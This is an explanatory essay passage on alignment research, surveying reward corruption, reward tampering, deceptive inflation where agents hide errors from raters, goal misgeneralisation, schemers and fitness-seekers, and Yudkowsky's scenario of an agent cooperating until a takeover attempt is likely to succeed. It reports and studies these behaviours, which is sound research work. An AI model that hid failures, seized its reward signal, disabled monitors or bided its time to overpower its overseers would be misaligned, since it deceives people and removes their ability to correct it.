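The robot has trouble because it learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues show that it can overcome this problem if it can also learn about a state while in a different one, which they call decoupled feedback. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of these places corrupts its observations. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the robot can check both rewards from each place, and both times it observes 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower.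 These must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both places to be corrupt.

If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward in a finite expected time, provided every state's reward is observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. Its average regret then falls to zero. The information could come from a supervisor's behaviour, from stories about what people value, or from occasional careful evaluations. But if the limit q could be wrong, the agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one where every source is corrupt in the same way. Such a limit is plausible for sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is, but less so for a supervisor who holds the same mistaken opinion everywhere.

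### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. Their argument rests on six assumptions.

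The argument first assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person. Such an agent will consider both that its reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on whatever number is in front of the camera. Its past experience fits both hypotheses. A critic can reply that an agent may perform well without any hypothesis about reward, as a chess program may just try to win. *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a related objection about model-free training. Cohen answers in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an agent cannot collect reward extremely well across many settings without trying to.

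The agent must also understand what it would gain and lose by learning, and act rationally on this. It would then recognize the value of an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may have no use for the result. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sighted agents and other possible remedies, such as imitating people, but have concerns about all of them.

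Cohen and colleagues next assume that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the box and against the camera. Someone who thinks that pretraining on human text teaches a system what people mean by their rewards could reject the argument here. They also assume that the agent would lose little reward by running the experiment under either hypothesis, since it only has to cover the lens with paper for a few seconds. But if the designers would notice and shut the agent down, it would lose much more, which gives it a reason to avoid the experiment or to wait until nobody is watching.

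If the agent puts the paper in front of the camera, it gets the reward, because its reward comes from the camera. The designers could make a rule that covering the camera gives no reward, but a similar problem would remain. Whatever the designers want a reward to mean, the agent receives one only when a reward is sent. So no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal was always to get the reward sent.

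The first of the two remaining assumptions is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out, in this case taking control of its reward. This doesn't hold for a program that can only output chess moves. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that exception, but points out that internet access would give an advanced system many complex actions. The second assumption is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker player in any game that it can possibly win.

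The agent and people compete for resources because, once the agent controls its reward, it can always use more energy to make an interruption slightly less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food. This step holds only if the agent values every increase in security, however small. An agent that was satisfied with a 99.9% chance of keeping its reward, or that cared only about the next day, would have much less reason to take the energy.

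Cohen does not expect every assumption to hold for every agent. Among systems that could take over the world and whose developers don't try to avoid his argument, he gives a 40% chance that at least 40% would violate the assumption about rational learning, and a 30% chance that at least 30% would violate the one about experiments that sacrifice little. He calls these numbers deliberately optimistic. But a single dangerous agent could cause a catastrophe, and he gives only a 10% chance that every such system would violate at least one assumption. He adds to this the chances that laws or other interventions prevent such systems, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 39% or more. These estimates are personal judgments, and several of the chances he adds up concern politics more than RL.

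### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unlike cameras, human raters have beliefs about what they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models trained on such raters' comparisons. The rater sees an observation, forms a belief about which sequence of states produced it, and judges the behaviour by the total reward she expects given that belief. The standard method treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

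In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can try the installation normally, skip it, or try it with a setting that hides error messages. Invented numbers show how relying on the log goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because it is harder to fix. Skipping is worth 0, and the installation succeeds 60% of the time. A normal attempt is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6.

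When the log contains no message, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 20%, she values the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.2, or about 2.5, while a normal attempt appears to be worth 1. Training will teach the agent to hide its errors unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is more than 83%.

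Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and scores higher as a result. The definition does not require intent to deceive. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up true value to avoid being underestimated. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the agent to print long logs that she would rather not read. They prove that when the state fully determines each observation, any policy produced by training that is not truly optimal must show at least one of these two faults compared with an optimal policy that training would reject.

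The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly what policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about its effects. She could then work out how good the policy was without looking at any logs, but no real rater knows this much.

A more practical idea is to model what the rater believes. If the developers of the robot claw had known that the trainers believed it was holding the ball, they could have attributed the approval to holding the ball. Lang and colleagues analyse how much a learner can infer when it knows the rater's beliefs exactly. The rater's choices then reveal the true value of every history, up to a constant and any changes to those values that would leave the value she expects the same for every observation.

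There is no such ambiguity in the example with the long logs, but there is with hidden errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the setting that hides errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the values she gives the two cases. A learner could give an enormous value to success with errors hidden and still match all of her choices. In three of four small tests with a simulated rater, modelling her beliefs produced the best policy where the standard method failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

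Real raters do not hold a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore represent a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the model of the rater's beliefs can be more general than the true one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their work is purely theoretical.

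This is consistent with the rule that identical observations must receive identical rewards, because Lang and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, and the corrected values apply to that fuller information. The method can therefore help when a computer has a complete record and the rater has seen only a summary, but not with the diamond if nobody has any information beyond the image.

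### How much can better evidence help?

Adding sensors reduces the number of states that look alike. Suppose the vault has several sensors, the agent must fake each reading separately, and the reward is 1 only if all of them report a diamond. If each fake works 99% of the time, faking ten sensors earns an average of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, which is still more than guarding earns. With eleven sensors, faking earns 0.895, which is less than guarding earns. If each fake works 99.9% of the time, the owner needs 106 sensors to make guarding the better choice. If all the sensors report through one computer, the agent may be able to fake every reading by breaking into it once.

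Inspections can be far more effective. Suppose that, with probability c, the owner opens the vault and bases the reward on whether the diamond is there. Guarding still earns 0.9. If the agent's fake images are perfect, faking earns (1 − c) + 0.1c = 1 − 0.9c. Guarding therefore earns more than faking once the owner inspects more than one time in nine, however good the images are. The inspected vault corresponds to the safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones.

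The inspection can also come later, which catches fakes that do not last, such as crumbs hidden under a rug. But an agent that receives its reward after a year learns slowly and has a year to prepare for the inspection. Harm that appears only after the inspection still goes unpunished.

Occasional inspections work only if the agent can neither predict when they will happen nor influence their results. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* states the general condition that an agent cannot manipulate the process by which it learns its reward if it has no influence over that process. Independent judges satisfy this condition if the agent cannot reach them, which is easier to arrange for a household robot than for the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind. Suppose the diamond is gone and the agent can convince an inspector otherwise with probability f. Faking then earns 0.1 + 0.9f even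 if the owner inspects every time. If f is greater than 8/9, this exceeds the 0.9 earned by guarding, and no number of inspections by the same people will make guarding the better choice.

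## Does an agent trained on reward come to want reward?

Suppose the reward is exactly right. The robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward of 1 whenever crumbs have really left the house, and no trick with the camera or the rug can change that. Premises 1 and 2 then pose no problem. But according to premise 3, training on this reward still does not determine what the robot will pursue in situations that training did not cover.

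In point 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the system keeps pursuing in new environments. A loss is a number that training pushes down, just as it pushes reward up. Training searches through possible networks until it finds one that scores well, and Yudkowsky expects the first one it finds to be pursuing something else that happened to go along with a good score. His main evidence is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim.

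Point 17 makes the broader claim that developers have no general way to give a system particular inner properties or to verify that it has them. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a system has the intended aims, because one with quite different aims might behave the same way to mislead developers.

These two points are compatible with points 18 and 19, which concern the danger of an agent that pursues its reward, despite the apparent conflict. Point 18 is the conditional claim that an agent would still be deadly even if it did end up wanting exactly the reward signal. The list therefore covers both outcomes. If training makes the agent want reward, the agent has a reason to seize the reward signal. Otherwise, nobody knows what the agent wants.

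### How a reward changes a network

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL agents will generally not come to want reward above all else. Turner wrote his doctorate on RL theory and says he used to believe the textbooks that describe agents as trying to maximise reward. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which are model-free and adjust the policy directly, as the learning rule for the robot vacuum cleaner does.

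A small extension of that rule shows the mechanism. Let the robot's inclination towards an action be θ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The feature x₁ is 1 if the network registers that the action would remove crumbs, and x₂ is 1 if it predicts that the action would bring reward; each is 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, so the probability p of taking the action starts at 0.5. Each time the robot takes the action, training adds η × reward × (1 − p) × x₁ to w₁ and updates w₂ in the same way, using x₂.

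Suppose the robot vacuums up some crumbs and gets a reward of 1, with η = 0.4. If its network does not predict reward, x₂ is 0, so w₁ rises to 0.2 and w₂ stays at 0 however large the reward is. If a second robot starts with a network that does predict reward, both weights rise to 0.2.

Each robot is now in a clean room with a button that sends it a reward. Pressing the button removes no crumbs, so x₁ is 0. The first robot may have since learned what the button does, which would make x₂ 1, but its w₂ is still 0, so it is no more inclined to press than before training. The second robot's inclination to press has risen to 0.2.

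Training a deep network changes its features as well as the weights on them, so a notion of reward could develop along the way. But Turner thinks it is easier for an update to strengthen computations the network already runs, so updates tend to do that, and early in training the robot's computations are about crumbs. He concludes that reward is a tool for shaping a network and that we should not read it as a statement of what is good. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

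One argument for expecting reward-seekers is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for obtaining reward, reaching goals and reaching red objects.

Another argument relies on theorems showing that certain RL algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of each state and repeatedly passes that value back to the states that lead to it. A huge reward anywhere will therefore eventually attract the agent, wherever it starts. By the same logic, an intensely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would draw everyone to it, including people who have never tried it. Turner points out that real agents don't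 explore thoroughly enough for these theorems to apply; a robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

He also thinks that an agent that understands the button has a reason to leave it alone. A robot that pursues clean floors can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing it, and that it would then clean less. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its aims. A robot that sought power for this reason would be hardly better for its owner than one that sought reward.

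### The objection to points 18 and 19

Turner replies to Yudkowsky's webcam example that nobody needs a function that is safe to maximise, because the trained agent won't be maximising it. The function only has to produce updates that give the agent good aims. He also argues that point 19 overstates what current methods can do when it says that, on paper, they can align a system to functions of its sense data and reward. In his view, developers don't know how to make an agent reliably care about those either. He agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody knows a reliable way to give a superintelligent agent values compatible with human ones.

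The objection weakens premise 2 but does not remove it. In the example of the diamond in the vault, faking scores best once the agent is skilled enough at it. On Turner's account, this does harm only if the agent tries faking during training, because the false reward then reinforces whatever led to the attempt. The robot claw learned to hold itself between the camera and the ball in this way, without needing to want approval. Designers who accept Turner's account must still keep false rewards rare during training, but they no longer need a reward that stays correct under every strategy a superintelligence could think of.

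### Networks that do pursue reward

Turner's argument is weakest for agents that plan, such as the model-based agent PlaNet, which does choose actions for the sake of predicted reward. Turner also discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that by definition maximises reward. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward signal, much as Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box. But he doubts that trained networks approximate AIXI, and he suspects that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation is spent searching through plans as it acts. It also matters what a planner's reward model has learned to predict reward from, which could be the clean floor or the number that the program sends.

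The writer Gwern Branwen argues that the conclusion fails even for model-free training, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that itself plans to get reward. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives reward. Turner's description fits a simple network with no inputs well. This network learns to pull the left lever, and if someone then moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the behavior.

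Next, Branwen considers a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. The same algorithm trains it through many swaps, and then its weights are fixed. When the levers swap again, it pulls the wrong one a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other, because it has learned to treat missing rewards as evidence of a swap.

Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a one in a thousand chance that someone swapped them before the run. Each failure on the usual lever multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After four failures, the odds of a swap are 256 to 999, so the usual lever is still the better bet. After five, they are 1,024 to 999, and a network that maximises expected reward should switch levers. Training favours a network that does this, even though the training algorithm contains no model of levers.

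Branwen notes that the reverse can also happen, with a simple rule such as "change levers after five failures" replacing all this inference and giving the same behaviour in this game. So we can't tell from behaviour in this game whether the network is calculating or following a rule. The two kinds of network would behave differently if the rules of the game changed.

His example shows that reward-seeking can arise, but only if the network observes its rewards and they move often enough that tracking them earns more reward than any fixed habit. Varied training might create similar pressure in a general-purpose system. If the vacuum cleaner learned a hundred tasks, each with its own feature like x₁, and the feature that predicts reward were active in all of them, the weight on predicted reward would get about a hundred updates for each update to a particular task's weight. Turner acknowledges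 this possibility, though he notes that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

### What Turner kept and what he gave up

Turner later reassessed his claims in light of 2025's language models. He still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimises, and that in realistic settings a reward function does not represent a goal. He still predicts, though with less confidence, that ordinary RL will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal.

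He withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system has no concept of reward early in training, so there are no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. This may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model learns about reward from text before RL begins. In the example with two weights, it starts out like the second robot. He is also less confident for two other reasons. A model may have picked up from its training text the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may then act it out. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

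Language models often hack their rewards, and many people took this as a refutation of Turner's essay. Turner answers that nearly all of this hacking consists of unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, and that his claim was about systems that value the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually nudged their company's model, Claude, towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

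That result concerns reward tampering, which is only one thing a reward-seeker might do. A model could also do its tasks as the graders want only to get reward, and Turner says nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even explicit reasoning such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, seeking reward for some further purpose, or valuing reward in itself. Yudkowsky describes this difficulty in point 17, and Turner agrees with him about it.

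Turner has said he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, after standard RL and with no instruction to maximise reward, meets two conditions. When it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, it must choose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself.

### Agents that pursue something else

If Turner is right, training can give an agent many different aims. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to show experimentally that an agent can learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. They use the term goal misgeneralisation when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it still acts competently but appears to optimise a different reward. The term does not cover incompetent behaviour, such as bumping into walls.

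Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and must dodge obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

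A success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But to vary the coin's position, the designers had to know that position was the problem. In a similar maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese's position varied within a region around that corner, the agent kept using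 location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal an agent should learn. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The designers may have had a preference, but the agent could not have learned it from the reward, even though the reward was correct.

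It is also hard to say exactly what such an agent wants. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits a goal of running right, but it also fits a goal of reaching a tall wall. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured running right. They also found that the part of the agent that chose actions had learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location.

These agents started with no knowledge of the world, but language models start with learned associations, which can interfere with a goal in another way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent moving around simple grids. When a locked door blocked its path, it fetched the key and reached its goal every time. But objects that looked like goals influenced its route even when they had no use. The paper conjectures that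 the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions did not fully suppress this association.

### Predicting what an agent will want

Goal misgeneralisation would be less worrying if developers could predict it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict it in agents that learn one goal and then another, a very simple model of the several stages of a language model's training.

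They trained agents in small mazes that each contained a goal with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps per goal. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 runs.

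These choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Early goals also had a lasting effect. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds.

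A simplified version of their theory explains how this can happen. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features equally until they total 4. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on red crosses, a red cross is already worth 2 because it is red, so training adds only another 2, raising red to 3 and cross to 1. An agent trained only on red crosses would value red and cross at 2 each.

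In this simplified version, the agent ends up valuing a red diamond at 5 and a red cross at 4, although its most recent training rewarded only red crosses. The real agents also showed strengthened shared features and weakened new ones. The full theory also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another.

The theory used 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, and correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct 77.28% of the time. The full theory also fit training sequences left out of the fitting almost as well as those included.

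This is some progress on point 17, because it predicts an inner property from an agent's training history. But Brown and Young knew in advance which features could matter, and could train hundreds of agents to find out how strongly each feature counted. A developer of a large language model doesn't have a complete list of the things the model might come to value. The researchers also used only one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

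### Different motives that earn the same reward

Researchers can easily separate two goals in a maze by moving an object, but separating them is harder in a system that understands its own training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a way to reason about such systems. It treats motives as patterns of thought that compete to survive training. The aim is to identify which patterns lead the system to act during training in ways that help those same patterns keep influencing it once it is in use.

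In the model, several kinds of motive could do equally well. A *fitness-seeker* wants to survive selection or wants something closely connected to it, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and seeks selection as a means to it. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together happen to score well.

In a coding task with a faulty test that only a wrong answer can pass, the kludge gives the wrong answer because it has a drive to pass tests, the reward-seeker because that answer scores well, and the schemer because it wants to be deployed. They behave differently once they have more options. A reward-seeker that could rewrite its own score would have a reason to do so, and a schemer would have a reason to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge is less likely to pursue a strategy very unlike anything in its training.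 The model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which the paper says may turn out to be the main influence.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker might want. It might want reward over a whole training episode (the set of actions that share a reward), or it might care only about the return on its current action (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow). In the usual set-up for language models, the only reward comes at the end of the episode, so both motives lead to the same behaviour in training. But an agent that cares only about its current action would find it almost impossible to take over the world in one move, whereas an agent that regards its whole deployment as one long episode would have time to try. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to influence what the deployed system does,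 even if it gets less reward as a result.

Redwood Research considers these motives plausible because each is a single simple aim that works in every task. Schemers have this advantage too, but they also need to keep reasoning that good scores serve their long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what they do in training, it might disappear and leave a plain fitness-seeker. Redwood Research does not claim that fitness-seekers are certain to appear.

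A developer might expose a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. The developer gives the model real control of its own training inside an isolated computer and watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do this if it believes the offer, even though it knows the developer may then decline to deploy it. A model that wants influence after deployment should avoid doing so.

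Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 30 seek reward, 10 seek influence and 60 are harmless, and the test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the others. If the developer throws out every model that fails, the share of dangerous models falls from 40% to about 18%, so the test is well worth running. But 10 of the 13 remaining dangerous models are influence-seekers, which the test can't detect. Training a model until it passes is riskier than throwing it out, because the training may teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer, or replace its motive with one that is harder to notice.

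More tests of the same sort may not settle which motive a system has. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* observes that current research on the characters of language models mostly catalogues their behaviour on a fixed range of prompts, which gives no principled way to distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour on those prompts. It calls for evidence from inside the models and for experiments in which competing motives would lead to different behaviour, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

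### What remains if the agent does not want reward

If Turner is right, an agent is less likely to cause disaster by wanting only reward and taking over its reward signal to get it. Cohen and colleagues' argument about advanced agents depends on that scenario, so it is weaker for any system whose training has reinforced narrower aims. The argument still largely applies to agents that plan explicitly for predicted reward, including the experience-driven agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build.

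Premise 3 holds whether or not trained agents come to want reward. The CoinRun agent wanted neither reward nor the coin. Turner wants designers to choose rewards for their effect on the network instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. That may be an easier problem, since people come to care about friends and pets through a learning process that involves reward. But to solve it reliably, designers would have to know in advance which aims a given course of training will produce. The closest anyone has come so far is to predict the preferences of maze agents with ten known features, and those predictions were wrong about one time in eight.

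## Why might alignment that holds in a weak system fail in a stronger one?

The agents that ran past their coins harmed nobody, and the researchers exposed the fault just by moving the coin. According to Premise 4, this way of finding and fixing faults stops working once agents are powerful enough. An agent may behave well at every level of ability that people can safely test, then badly at the first level they can't.

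### From safe training to dangerous use

In point 10 of MIRI's edition of the list, Yudkowsky observes that nobody can train a system by letting it try to kill people and giving it a low score when it succeeds. Developers have to train at a level of ability where even an unaligned system is harmless, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to a level where an unaligned system is deadly. He adds in point 11 that the system can't practise the most important tasks. It couldn't make a thousand failed attempts to burn all the world's GPUs, for example, because people would notice. Its abilities and its alignment therefore both have to hold in conditions far from those of its training.

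Points 12 to 14 give reasons why alignment might not hold in a stronger system. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, so some faults show up only later, and a fault that developers have trained away may return. One such fault is changing outward behaviour to deceive the programmers. Yudkowsky guesses that this might come about midway in the order in which problems appear, in which case around half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after systems had started to deceive. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in weak systems, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find remedies that still worked in a much stronger system.

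Point 14 concerns the option of overpowering the programmers, which a system seriously considers only when it expects to win. Its behaviour can therefore change even if its goals don't. Suppose an agent values working for its owners at 10, seizing control at 100, and a failed attempt at 0, because the owners would then shut it down. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 100p, so the agent cooperates while p is below 10%. Let p be 2% for the first version and rise by two percentage points with each new one. The first four versions cooperate, the fifth is indifferent, and the sixth tries to take over. An agent that expected to grow stronger might wait longer. This example assumes that the agent had the wrong goals from the start, but the owners could not have learned that from the first four versions' behaviour.

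Yudkowsky also expects abilities to grow quickly at some stage (point 15), and many of the conditions that alignment relied on to fail at about the same time. Developers who could have dealt with these failures one by one would have to deal with them together.

### Experiments with stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden changes of this kind in simulations. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. For each proxy they trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward. Five of the proxies led to reward hacking. For four of those five, the true reward fell sharply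 at a certain size, where the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that are joining a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there, which kept the average speed higher even though the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Suppose ten cars on the highway drive at 100 km/h and one waits on the ramp. The average speed is about 91 km/h. If the eleventh car merges and slows everyone to 85 km/h, the average falls to 85 km/h.

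The COVID agents' proxy reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political consequences. Larger agents imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But they acted before an outbreak was visible, which may provoke unrest.

Besides greater model size, longer training in Riverraid, finer control of the cars and more virus testing also tended to lower the true reward. Checking whether the proxy was correlated with the true reward would have given little warning, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred.

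Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad policies without seeing the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a small policy that people had already judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which guessing would do half the time. The best score on any task was 89%, but each of the three detectors they compared in detail scored below 60% on at least one task.

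More ability did not always hurt. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents trained on it flew better, survived longer, and earned more points in the actual game. The experiment supports point 12 more than points 13 and 14, because none of these agents hid anything. The researchers trained each size separately and could compute the true reward, so they saw every drop in it.

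Later results are mixed. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference in over-optimisation between language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that as tasks become more varied, reward hacking becomes inevitable somewhere, because a finite number of samples includes too few of the rare situations with high losses. If a harmful situation comes up once in a million cases, 100,000 random checks have a 90% chance of missing it, but a strong agent that gains from it can seek it out every time. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the cases most critical to safety instead of covering everything evenly. This helps only if the overseers know which cases those are.

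### Why abilities might carry over when goals do not

In point 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects a system's abilities to survive new conditions better than its alignment. When false beliefs lead an agent to make wrong predictions, training corrects the beliefs. Beliefs about the world therefore converge on roughly one answer, which remains useful in new conditions. Goals don't converge on a single answer in this way, because nothing corrects a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour as the right one throughout training. The CoinRun agent, which kept its skill at dodging obstacles but ran to the wrong place, fits this description.

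In point 22, Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why it is useful for so many tasks, and that alignment has no comparable core for training to find.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is again human evolution. People's abilities eventually took them to the Moon, but their goals diverged from reproduction, as contraception shows. He stresses that this happened late. He puts the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human power, and says people's goals had not diverged even then. Modern technology arrived in a short burst near the end. Anyone who had checked earlier whether people's behaviour still served reproduction would have been reassured.

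Turner thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison for RL than evolution is. Evolution selects genes, which only indirectly influence what a brain will value. RL changes the network itself in many small steps, which is closer to how a brain learns from its own reward circuitry and from predicting what it will perceive. Lifetime learning has also produced human values billions of times, whereas evolution is a single case. Turner grants that brains differ from neural networks, but argues that evolution differs from them more in nearly every respect.

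The closer comparison still supports premise 3, because Turner says that people's values do not match their reward circuitry. It is more encouraging about premise 4. Children become much more capable as they grow up, and most still care about their families afterwards. But they grow up among people who are about as capable as they will ever be, so childhood is weak evidence about a mind that becomes more capable than everyone around it. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection and replied that evolution is the only known case of an outer training process producing a general intelligence. One case shows that such a break can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often to expect one.

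Turner also disputes the idea that alignment has a separate tendency not to carry over to stronger systems. An agent that really cares about bananas midway through training has a reason to steer the rest of its training so that it keeps making bananas. If it later fills the world with other fruit, it probably never had the right goal. He admits that this is not an airtight argument for safety. An agent that has learned the wrong goal would have just as much reason to protect it.

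### Crossing the gap in small steps

Developers might be able to move from safe systems to dangerous ones in small steps, by aligning one generation of AI, using it to help study and train a slightly stronger one, and repeating. The methods that worked on GPT-3, for example, would only have to last until the next generation, when developers could improve them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Yudkowsky's list in 2022, thinks that AI too weak for a pivotal act could still reduce the danger by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks to governments.

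Supporters of this plan can point out that developers now train language models on many short tasks whose results are easy to check, and that a model improves fastest at the tasks it trains on. Some of these tasks help with safety, such as spotting reward hacking or reviewing records of another model's behaviour, so systems could become useful for alignment before they become dangerous. They also note that AI has improved through a long series of releases since 2022 without the simultaneous breakdown that point 15 describes.

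Critics answer that large improvements in one skill usually come with improvements in others. A model good enough to do much of the work of aligning its successor would also be good at things its developers don't want it to be able to do. The work that is easiest to score, such as programming, also speeds up the building of stronger AI, while the conceptual parts of alignment research are hard to score.

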